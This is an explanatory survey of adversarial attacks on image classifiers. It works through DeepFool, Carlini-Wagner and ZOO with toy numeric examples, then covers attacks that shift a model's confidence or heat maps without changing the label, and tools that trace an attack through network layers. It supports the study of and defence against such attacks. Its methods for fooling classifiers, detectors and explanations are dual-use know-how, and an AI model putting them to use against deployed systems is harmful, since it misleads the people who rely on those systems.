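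2. Compute how fast that gap closes as the pixels change, which is the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients.
3. Divide the gap by this rate to estimate the distance to each rival class, and pick the nearest.
4. Move the image by that distance, straight towards the estimated boundary.
5. If the label hasn't changed, return to the first step from the new image.
6. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02, so that the image ends up past the boundary and not on it.

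The third step helps explain why an untargeted attack ends in one wrong class rather than another. Suppose that for the cat picture, the fox logit is 2 below the cat logit and the bus logit is 4 below it. If the bus gap closes four times as fast as the fox gap, the bus boundary is half as far away as the fox boundary, even though "fox" was the model's second choice on the clean image.

The ten-number classifier is linear, so DeepFool needs only one pass. The shortest route to the boundary changes every input by 3/10 = 0.3, a Euclidean length of about 0.95. Multiplying these changes by 1.02 makes each one 0.306, which gives a score of 0.06 and a probability of 51.5% for class 1. If the size limit applies to the largest change to any input, DeepFool divides the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences, the same formula that gave the threshold of 0.3.

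DeepFool is a greedy method and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation when the network's decision boundaries are curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that its perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison favors DeepFool because it fitted the perturbation size to each image, while the fast gradient sign method used one ε for all images, set high enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

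Carlini and Wagner's attack puts both aims, a small change and a wrong label, into one quantity to minimise:

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation δ. In the second term, $z_t$ is the logit of the target class *t*, and the inner maximum is the highest logit of any other class. While the target logit is below that maximum, the second term is positive and shrinks as the gap narrows. With κ = 0, it reaches zero when the two are equal, and after that the objective depends only on the size of the perturbation.

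The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. On the ten-number classifier, with class 1 as the target and every input changed by ε, the quantity to minimize is $10\varepsilon^2 + c(3 - 10\varepsilon)$ up to the boundary, and its minimum is at ε = *c*/2. With *c* = 0.4, the attack stops at ε = 0.2, short of the boundary, and fails. With *c* = 0.6, it reaches the boundary at ε = 0.3, and a larger *c* takes it no further. For a real network, the right *c* isn't known in advance, so Carlini and Wagner search for it, running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value they try.

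"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports untargeted perturbations on Inception v3 with an average Euclidean length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The average rose to 0.96 for a random target class and to 2.22 for the least likely one. These lengths are upper limits on the true minimums, because a better search may find smaller perturbations.

A minimum-size attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it ends with the two leading classes almost tied. On the ten-number classifier, DeepFool finishes with 51.5% confidence in the wrong class. With the same model, clean input and direction, a fixed-budget attack reaches 88.1% at ε = 0.5 and 99.9% at ε = 1. The panda image's 99.3% confidence for "gibbon" also came from a fixed-budget attack, so it doesn't show how much of the .007 budget was needed to change the label.

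When κ is above zero, the minimum-size attack continues past the point where the label changes, until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ. For the ten-number classifier, κ = 5 requires a change of 0.8 per input and gives 99.3% confidence. In a model with 1,000 classes, the same lead guarantees only about 13% confidence, because the other 999 logits could all be just 5 below the target's.

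Rounding can undo an attack that ends just past the boundary. If the ten-number classifier's inputs are stored to one decimal place, DeepFool's 0.306 becomes 0.3, and the label returns to class 0. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem when they rounded their images to whole 8-bit values. When rounding undid an attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again.

All of these methods need gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradients by finite differences, which *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes as a common approach. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) combines this approach with an objective like Carlini and Wagner's. It compares the output when one pixel value is slightly raised with the output when it is slightly lowered, and divides the difference in output by the difference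 in pixel value.

Raising the ten-number classifier's first input by 0.01 gives class 1 a probability of 4.698%, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 4.788%. The slope is about −0.045, which matches the true derivative. Each slope takes two queries, so all ten take 20, but a single gradient for a 224-by-224 colour image would take 301,056. ZOO therefore updates only a few randomly chosen values at a time. It also uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which keep changing where the probabilities are nearly flat.

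### Slices through the decision regions

A plot along one direction can be extended to a two-dimensional map. Each point on the map's grid represents the clean image plus some amount of each of two chosen directions in the space of images, and its colour shows the label the model predicts for the resulting image. The clean image sits at the centre. The coloured areas are a flat slice through the model's decision regions, the sets of images that get each label. Any three images lie in a common plane, so one slice can contain the clean image and two different adversarial versions of it.

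In a linear classifier, the images with a given label form a region with flat faces, one for each rival class that borders it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues draw this region to explain their attack, which moves the image toward the nearest face. A slice through the region has straight edges. A neural network's regions can have curved edges, and a slice may show patches of one label surrounded by another.

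The choice of directions largely determines what the slice shows. For the ten-number classifier, suppose the horizontal direction follows the signs of the weights, and the vertical direction is a pattern in which five changes raise the score and five lower it by the same amount. The boundary then appears as a vertical line at 0.3. If both directions are patterns like the vertical one, the score is −3 everywhere, and the whole slice has the colour of class 0. This second slice is also correct, but it doesn't suggest that the classifier is easy to fool.

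If the boundary is flat and the slice follows two random perpendicular directions, the boundary typically lies about $\sqrt{n/2}$ times as far from the clean image in the slice as it does in the full input space, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is about twice as far for ten inputs and about 274 times as far for 150,528, which usually puts the boundary off the edge of the map. Random slices of image classifiers can therefore look reassuringly uniform, for the same reason that random noise seldom changes a label.

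A slice made with an attack direction has the opposite bias, because the attack chose that direction to change the prediction. The colours don't show how common such directions are. Two regions that look separate may connect outside the plane, and the nearest boundary may lie in a direction that the slice leaves out. Shading each point by its margin at least shows how close the label is to changing, whereas shading by confidence often hides this because most of the map will be near 100%.

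### What confidence after an attack tells a user

A fooled model can still be confident, so its output alone may not reveal the error. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, which misclassified 89.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a class a high probability only if the image is close to a stored template. Under the same attack, an RBF network got 55.4% of the digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

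A user could discard any answer the RBF network gives with low confidence, but its 1.2% isn't on the same scale as the other network's percentage. A softmax over ten classes can't give its top class less than 10%, so the 1.2% must come from a different kind of output. The RBF network was also a weak classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues found that its units did not cope with ordinary variation in the images, and that the training error stayed high when they tried deeper versions.

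After training on adversarial images, the maxout network made fewer mistakes, but its confidence in them did not fall much and still averaged 81.4%. High confidence in a wrong label can also occur without an attack. An ordinarily trained maxout network mistook random noise for digits with an average confidence of 92.8%.

These are old, small models, and later results don't all agree. In the digit examples in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks often left the baseline model's probability spread over several classes, so confidence sometimes falls when a model is fooled. Whether it falls depends on the attack's objective and stopping point as well as on the model. An attacker who knows that the user discards uncertain answers can raise κ, or enlarge the perturbation up to the limit ε, until the confidence looks normal.

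An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of both outcomes for one photograph of a Samoyed dog. ResNet50 labelled the clean image "Samoyed" with 40.1% confidence. At ε = 0.03, one perturbation changed the label to "Eskimo" with 76% confidence, while another kept "Samoyed" but cut its confidence to 2.3%. Because "Samoyed" was still the top class at 2.3%, the remaining probability must have been spread over at least 43 other classes. The preprint is an unfinished draft with empty results tables, so it supports nothing beyond this example.

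Obadinma and colleagues measured how far an attack can shift confidence without changing the label, averaged over whole datasets. Their score-based attack tries random changes and keeps one only if it moves the confidence in the intended direction and leaves the label unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 91.6% and an accuracy of 88.1%. The attack could lower the average confidence to 46.5% or raise it to 99.6% without changing the accuracy. Lowering the confidence took an average of about 74 queries per image.

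They also tracked expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It rose steeply as ε grew and then levelled off. One likely reason is that the label must stay the same, so once the two leading classes are almost tied, a larger ε can't push the top class much lower.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with about 80% confidence, lowering it by 10 percentage points took 6.5 queries on average, while raising it by 10 points took 9.8. The softmax explains part of this difference. With two classes, going from 80% to 70% lowers the margin by 0.54, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.81, about 1.5 times as much. The gap in queries was wider for images that started at 90%, where each additional point of confidence takes a larger change in the margin.

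*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in models designed to report their own uncertainty. These models are supposed to spread their probabilities evenly when an image is unfamiliar. Larger perturbations made them more certain about unfamiliar images, but this was harder than making them less certain about familiar ones. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in certainty between the two groups. Keeping only the most certain predictions then gave far less accurate results than before the attack.

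*The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies classifiers for networks of linked items, notes that even minimal gradient-based changes often alter the label. An attack meant to lower confidence without changing the label has to shrink the margin without reaching zero, so it needs to check the label as well as limit the size of the perturbation.

The same weakness appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed each value in an image by at most 8/255 and required the model's full written answer to stay identical. They tested 84 combinations of four models, three sets of questions and seven ways of reading confidence from inside a model. They scored each combination by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong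 one, so a useless measure scores 0.5. Typical scores on clean images were between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, 83 of the 84 combinations fell below 0.5, most of them close to zero.

A real attacker usually lacks that knowledge. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could fairly test an attacker without it on two confidence measures. Simply lowering high confidences and raising low ones still brought the scores for both measures below 0.5. Using a second, independent model to judge the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. The attack needs full access to the answering model, and its images do not work on other models. Some of the changes are visible on close inspection.

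Such images are harder to detect than ordinary adversarial ones. One detector that Obadinma and colleagues tried on CIFAR-100 separated ordinary attacked images from clean ones perfectly, scoring 100 on a scale where guessing gets 50. It scored 70.5 on images with lowered confidence and 52.3 on images with raised confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against a fixed attack often fail once the attacker knows how they work.

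According to *CalCErt* (2026), which proposes a calibration guarantee for medical image classifiers, almost all existing certificates guarantee only that the predicted class will stay the same within a given perturbation size. A scan could therefore keep its certified label while the classifier's confidence fell far enough to change what a doctor does next.

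## Which pixels carried the change in the prediction?

A figure of an adversarial attack usually has three panels: the clean image, the adversarial image and the difference between them. The difference is too faint to see, so its panel shows it amplified and added to grey, with raised values light and lowered ones dark. A fast gradient sign perturbation raises or lowers almost every value by the same amount, so the panel looks like an even speckle that shows the sign of each derivative but not its size.

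Pixels that change equally can have very different effects. In the version of the ten-number classifier with an eleventh input whose weight is 40, moving all eleven inputs by 0.1 raises the score by 5. A difference image would show eleven equal changes, but the eleventh input contributes 4 of the 5 points and each of the others contributes 0.1.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, found the same mismatch in photographs. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and measured how much each square reduces the size of the perturbation needed to reach a chosen wrong class, by rerunning the attack many times and preventing it from changing different squares. Each square's share of the reduction is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a player adds to each group it could join. In a photograph of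 a girl, an attack with a limit on the largest change spread its perturbation evenly over the picture, but the squares with the highest shares were on her face.

They also attacked the images with a method that keeps the perturbation's Euclidean length small. The two attacks put their changes in different places but relied on similar regions. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, the maps of perturbation size scored between 0.47 and 0.67 across three networks and four datasets, while the maps of each pixel's share of the change in the prediction scored between 0.68 and 0.76. Each score is an average over only ten images. The comparison also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, which exaggerates small differences in a nearly even perturbation.

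For the attack that kept the Euclidean length small, the squares that changed most usually had the highest shares too. This kind of attack changes the most influential values the most, so a difference image is a better guide to it.

### Multiplying each change by the gradient

The simplest way to account for effect as well as size is to multiply each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by $g_i$, the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel at the clean image:

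$$\text{share}_i = g_i\,\delta_i.$$

For a linear score, these shares are exact. Each input of the ten-number classifier gets 0.5, and the ten shares add up to the full rise of 5. If the output is the loss and the attack is the fast gradient sign method, each share is ε times the size of the derivative at that pixel. A map of the shares therefore shows where the derivative is large or small, which the difference image does not.

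In a neural network, the effect of one pixel also depends on the others. For example, if $F(a, b) = ab$ and the inputs move from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Both derivatives are 1 at the starting point, so multiplying each by the change in its input attributes 2 to *a* and 1 to *b*, for a total of 3. The remaining 2 is the product of the two changes, and it appears only when both inputs change.

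Taking the derivatives at the end point doesn't help, because the shares become 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The derivative at the end point can also be zero even though the input mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving *x* from 0 to 2 causes the whole rise, but *x* gets a share of zero because the derivative at 2 is zero.

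### Integrated gradients from the clean image to the adversarial one

The method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan propose, integrated gradients, averages each derivative along a straight path between two inputs. They usually start the path at a black image, in order to explain an ordinary prediction. To explain an attack, we can start at the clean image *x* and end at the adversarial image *x* + δ:

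$$\text{share}_i = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x + t\delta)\,dt.$$

In the example, *a* is 1 + 2*t* and *b* is 1 + *t* as *t* runs from 0 to 1. The derivative of *ab* with respect to *a* is *b*, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the attribution to *a* is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to *b* is *a*, which averages 2, so the attribution to *b* is 1 × 2 = 2. The attributions add up to 5, the true change in *ab*. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any network built from the usual parts.

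In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. With 20 points, their formula gives 3.05 and 2.05 for the example, a total that is 2% too high.

They also warn against using an adversarial image as the starting point, because traces of the attack could then show up in the explanation. When we are explaining the attack itself, we want to see those traces. The path also stays close to real pictures, since every image on it lies within ε of the clean one, while a path from black passes through darkened images.

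In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) use the same integral between a clean and a perturbed image to divide the change in the loss among the pixels, and extend it to neurons inside the network. They point out that large shares can cancel. If half the pixels raise the loss by 10 and the other half lower it by 10, the total change is zero, and someone who looked only at the output would think the perturbation had done nothing.

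Attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still divide the change differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on the function min(*a*, *b*) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the entire rise of 1 to *a*, because *a* is the smaller input all along the straight path. The Shapley method changes one input at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. The rise always happens when the second input changes, so each input gets one half. Each method's attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

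They did argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that the method is unique under four other sets of conditions. Someone who doesn't accept any of those sets has no mathematical reason to prefer these shares to others with the same total.

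### Which output to divide

All of these methods divide the change in a single number among the pixels, and confidence is a poor choice for that number. In the ten-number classifier, gradient-times-change accounts exactly for the change in the score. For the probability of class 1, however, it predicts a rise of 22.6 percentage points when the true rise is about 83, because the S-curve is still nearly flat at the clean image. Integrated gradients get the total right, but in a real network most of that total would come from the short stretch of the path where the curve is steep, so pixels that mattered elsewhere on the path would get little credit.

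Using a single logit can also mislead. In the attack on the cat picture, the cat's logit rose slightly, so dividing that rise among the pixels would only explain why the image became more cat-like. Dividing the change in the margin would also account for the fox's logit.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, make the same criticism of Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the regions that support one logit. They first subtract a summary of the other logits from that logit. The summary can be their highest value, their mean or a smooth compromise between the two. Subtracting the highest value gives the margin. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes they recommend the mean, because they expect it to give less noisy maps.

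Maps based on the mean of the wrong logits could miss the class that the classifier predicts after an attack. If that class gains 6 points and the other 998 wrong classes don't move, the mean rises by only 0.006. Piland and colleagues tested their method on models they had retrained to produce misleading maps, not on altered images, so their results don't show which summary of the wrong logits works best for explaining an attack.

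If the strongest wrong class changes along the path, the shares of the margin mix evidence about several classes. Dividing the gap between a fixed pair of classes, such as panda and gibbon, among the pixels avoids this. The gap equals the margin at the adversarial image, where "gibbon" is the top class, but it may be larger than the margin at the clean image.

### Putting clean pixels back

Anyone who can run the model can check a set of shares by experiment:

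1. Split the image into regions.
2. Start with the adversarial image and copy the clean pixels back into one region.
3. Run the model and record the margin.
4. Divide the margin regained by the total margin that the attack took away.
5. Return to the full adversarial image and repeat with the next region.

In the ten-number classifier, restoring any one input lowers the score by 0.5, which undoes 10% of the attack. Restoring any four lowers the score to zero, and the original label returns.

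This test gives causal evidence about the model because it involves changing the input and observing the result. Attribution methods generally don't provide such evidence. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of them compute associations relative to some reference, and these are causal only under further assumptions that researchers rarely state.

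A similar test scrambles the most important pixels of an ordinary image and measures the drop in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such a strange image. This objection is weaker here because every partly restored image is still within ε of the clean one.

Interactions between pixels are a more serious problem. For *ab*, with (1, 1) as the clean input and (3, 2) as the adversarial one, the answer depends on whether we add changes or remove them:

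| Procedure | Credited to *a* | Credited to *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the clean input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Restore one input of the adversarial pair | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The joint effect of 2 appears only when both inputs are changed. Restoring either input removes it, so a test that restores one input at a time counts it twice. Making each change on its own never produces it. Integrated gradients split it evenly, assigning 1 to each input.

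Restoring regions one by one can also miss an effect. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, and an attack raises both from 0 to 1. Restoring either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each appears to have no effect, although restoring both returns the output to 0. It therefore helps to restore groups of regions as well as single ones.

The number of possible groups doubles with each added region, so Wang and colleagues tried a random sample. They kept the perturbation in some blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, removed it from the rest, and recorded the target class's logit minus the true class's. They then calculated each group's share of the change as a single unit and compared it with the sum of its members' separate shares. If the group's share was larger, its members were reinforcing one another. They merged neighbouring blocks that interacted strongly, which split each perturbation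 into components.

The components often didn't match anything a person would recognise. In the photograph of the girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. A restoration test that treats "the face" or "the hair" as a region may therefore split groups of pixels that jointly affect the prediction.

Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time and compared its effects on the two logits. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, 32% to 44% of the components in ordinarily trained networks affected the true class's logit more than the target class's. In networks trained on adversarial images, 48% to 63% did. These figures compare only the sizes of the effects, so a component that raised the true class's logit would count the same as one that lowered it.

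Interactions between pixels should matter less when the perturbation is small. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) expresses the sum of pairwise interactions as $\delta^T H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. If $H$ stays the same, halving the perturbation halves each pixel's gradient-times-change share but reduces this sum to a quarter.

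### Heat maps before and after an attack

Many papers instead show heat maps, also called saliency maps, of the clean and adversarial images side by side. A heat map colours each part of an image by its importance to one of the model's outputs. The simplest kind plots the size of the output's derivative with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM uses the grids of numbers, called feature maps, in one of the network's last layers. It weights each feature map by the average derivative of the chosen logit with respect to the map's values, adds the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For a 224-by-224 image, a DenseNet's grid has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to show which pixels changed the prediction.

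The two maps often explain different outputs, because programs usually explain the predicted class. The first map shows support for "panda" and the second shows support for "gibbon", and these could differ even on the same image. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM on attacked images but always explains the attacker's target class, even when the attack fails. It uses the maps only as a rough guide to location and makes no causal claims from them.

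Even for a fixed output, subtracting one map from the other doesn't show which pixels carried the change. Suppose that only *a* changes in our example, so the inputs go from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and the output rises by 2. Integrated gradients with a starting point of (0, 0), the equivalent of a black image, split *ab* evenly between the inputs, giving each 0.5 before the attack and 1.5 after it. Subtracting the maps would therefore credit the unchanged *b* with half the increase. With the clean input as the starting point, integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to *a*.

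An attack can also change the label without changing a gradient heat map of the score. In the ten-number classifier, the derivatives of the score are the weights, which don't depend on the input.

### Moving the heat map without changing the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the heat maps themselves. They took 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. Each attack took up to 300 small steps to make the new heat map as different as possible from the old one, and they kept only altered images whose label stayed the same. One version lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third shifted the map for a picture of a lorry to a cloud above it. The confidence changed little.

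The experiment covered three kinds of heat map: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference image. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate. But even random noise of size 8 had a large effect on all three, with fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels staying in the top 1,000 on average. The maps mostly kept their broad shape, so they would look more stable to a viewer than the 30% figure implies.

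Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made an image's heat map match a picture of their choice. They took pairs of ImageNet images and altered one of them over a few thousand steps until its heat map resembled the other's, while penalising any change in the network's outputs. They tested six heat-map methods on the VGG-16 network, with 100 images for each method. All the labels stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. In their best-known example, the heat map of an almost unchanged photograph reads "this explanation was manipulated".

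They trace this to curvature. The images that give the same output as the clean one form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. For example, moving from (*a*, *b*) = (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) keeps the product *ab* at 1 but changes its derivatives from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2). As a result, *b* goes from looking as important as *a* to looking four times as important.

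Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the problem by computing the heat map from a smoothed copy of the network, in which curves replace the sharp corners in the units' activation functions. This recovered the original maps from the manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also harder to attack directly. However, they describe the smoothed copy, which differs slightly from the network that made the prediction.

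Ghorbani and colleagues caution that these results do not mean the heat-map methods are broken. A gradient map correctly shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel for one particular image. If two nearly identical images have very different maps, the network's sensitivity differs between them.

Later work has made these attacks easier to carry out. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and heat maps. To attack a picture of a dog that the model might also take for a cat, it finds an image that the model very confidently labels "cat". It then uses that image's heat map to select the most important pixel values and blends them faintly into the dog picture in a single step.

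They compared the attack with random noise using DeepLIFT SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that averages over many reference images. At the faintest blend, with the attack using 10% of the values, a vision transformer's heat map changed by 72%, compared with 32% for noise. The model's confidence moved by about one percentage point. For ResNet-18, the heat map changed by 38% under the attack and 35% under noise. When the attack used only 1% or 5% of the values, noise changed the ResNet-18 map more at every blend strength. A change of a third in a ResNet-18 heat map is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate attack.

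Training can make heat maps more stable. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a windflower, only 0.1% of an ordinary model's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack, compared with about 60% for models trained to keep their heat maps stable. But stability alone isn't a sign of quality. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that a model's maps may become most stable only after its accuracy has fallen to chance.

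The choice of attribution method can change an explanation as much as the attack does. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that all attribution methods make assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. Comparing the maps for the original and attacked images therefore requires using the same method, reference image and classifier output for both.

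A heat map that shifts after an attack shows that the model responds differently to small changes around the clean and attacked images. The shift can suggest which regions to test, but it can't by itself explain the wrong label, since either can change without the other. If random noise of the same size shifts the map just as far, the shift isn't specific to the attack. If the attack shifts it much further, towards one region, restoring the clean pixels there will show how much of the lost margin depends on the changes to those pixels.

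## What happens inside the network on the way to the wrong answer?

A neural network computes its logits in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Running the clean and adversarial images through the same network and subtracting one set of activations from the other at every layer shows how the attack changes them. Anything random in the network has to be switched off first, or the two runs will differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

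Layers differ in size and scale, so a raw difference of 10 may be large in one layer and trivial in the next. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, therefore divide the difference by the size of the clean activations:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}.$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the clean image, $f_l(x')$ is the list for the altered one, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values.

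The relative change grows even in the ten-number classifier, which has only an input and a score. The inputs have a total absolute value of 23, and the attack changes them by 5 in total, or 22%. The score goes from −3 to 2, a change of 167%. Random changes of the same size, with signs chosen by coin flip, typically move the score by about 1.6, or 53%. The relative change grows even for this noise because the products of weights and inputs mostly cancel in the clean score, leaving a small number to divide by. A curve that rises with depth therefore has to be compared with one for random noise.

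Liao and colleagues plotted the relative difference at each layer of Inception v3, averaged over 30 adversarial images. The attack's difference grew through the layers and ended far above that of random noise. They then trained a second network, a denoiser, to restore the original pixels of attacked images. On their strongest white-box attacks, it cut the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers until it was almost as large as it was without the denoiser. Another denoiser, trained to restore the logits, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its images differed more from the clean ones in pixels than the attacked images did.

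Newer measurements suggest the growth is uneven. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares attacks with harmless transformations of the same images and finds that the extra change caused by attacks builds up at a few steps between layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports averages for ViT-B, a vision transformer. This kind of network splits an image into patches and decides the class from one extra list of numbers, the CLS token. The similarity between the clean and adversarial CLS tokens stayed high in layers 0 to 2 and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the adversarial token also moved towards the target class.

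Both ends of that curve are almost guaranteed. The first layers can't differ much because the attack barely changes the pixels, and the last layers must differ because the labels do. It is more informative to see where the change happens in between, but an average over many images doesn't show where it happens for any one of them.

### Finding the feature maps a prediction depends on

Layer totals also don't show which features changed. AEVis, a visual analysis tool that Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built for machine-learning experts, works with feature maps, each of which responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Picking the most active maps would be simple, but an earlier paper on the tool, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), includes an example where that gives a misleading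 result. AEVis instead looks for the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the prediction:

$$\min_{F_s \subseteq F}\; \left(p(x) - p(x; F_s)\right)^2 + \lambda |F_s|.$$

*F* is the set of all feature maps and $F_s$ is the subset to keep. The first term measures how much the prediction changes when the network uses only that subset, the second penalises large subsets, and λ sets the balance between the two. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so AEVis gives each map a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The maps it keeps, with their connections, form the image's "datapath".

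An image can have several equally good datapaths. In a small network, Cao and colleagues found two for the same picture of a deer, because two different feature maps both detected deer heads. If the extraction kept one for the clean image and the other for the adversarial image, the datapaths would seem to diverge where nothing had changed. AEVis reduces this risk by extracting the datapaths one after another and penalising each for differing from the earlier ones.

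The main view shows three datapaths as curves running through the layers. The adversarial image's curve lies between the curves for its clean original and an ordinary image from the wrong class, and the gaps show how much the datapaths differ. Users can open a layer to see which feature maps the datapaths share, and trace a chosen patch of activation back to the earlier maps that contributed most to it.

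In the paper's main case, an expert examined an adversarial image of a panda's head that ResNet-101 had misclassified as a guenon, a kind of monkey. A feature map that detected round black patches was active over the panda's ear in the original image but not in the adversarial one. The expert traced this back to an early map for black-and-white boundaries, which had not responded to the outline of the ear. He then worked backwards from the wrong answer, starting with a map that detected monkeys, then one for monkey faces, then one for animal eyes. The eye map had responded to a small eye-like spot in the top right corner of the adversarial image. He concluded that the perturbation had created this spot and also hidden the ear from the network.

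The story is plausible, but it is one expert's reading of one image. The guenon picture was also a favourable choice, since its datapath was the closest of ten to the adversarial panda's. Cao and colleagues looked for the same pattern of parting and merging in 100 ImageNet classes and found it for only about 4% of the adversarial images, even when they compared each with its most similar target image. Their criterion was strict, requiring the adversarial path to shift steadily towards the target over the last eight layers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that most attacks follow this pattern.

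The 4% figure also depends on the extraction method. An older method found the pattern in about 1% of cases. Cao and colleagues count the higher figure as a success because no one knows the true datapaths, but a method that favours shared feature maps could also make paths look more alike than they are.

### Which neurons an attack excites across a class

Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, address whole groups of images. Their tool shows how targeted attacks push InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, from one ImageNet class to another. It calls each feature map a neuron and selects what to draw in four steps:

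1. For each image, record the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the picture.
2. Take the median of these values over all the images in a set. This is the neuron's importance for that set. The sets are clean images of the original class, clean images of the target class, and successfully attacked images at each of ten perturbation sizes.
3. In each layer, keep the ten most important neurons for each clean set and the five most important for each attacked set.
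4. For each connection, compute the strongest signal that it carries to the next layer, and again take the median over the images.

A neuron's excitation is its importance for the attacked images minus its importance for the clean ones. A negative value means the attack inhibits the neuron. Bluff draws the neurons as a graph and colours them by whether they matter for the original class, the target class, both, or only the attacked images.

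In one case, attacks made the classifier label images of diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Vine snakes are green, but the attacked images strongly activated neurons that respond to blue things such as blue birds. Neither kind of snake normally activates these neurons. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack activates them as an indirect way to activate the neurons for green leaves and green bumps. They also compared two limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Among the most active neurons, 28 were important only for attacked images when the limit was 0.1, compared with 9 when it was 0.5. The count also fell for two other pairs of classes, from 42 to 16 and from 29 to 8. They conclude that weak attacks work by slightly changing many unrelated features.

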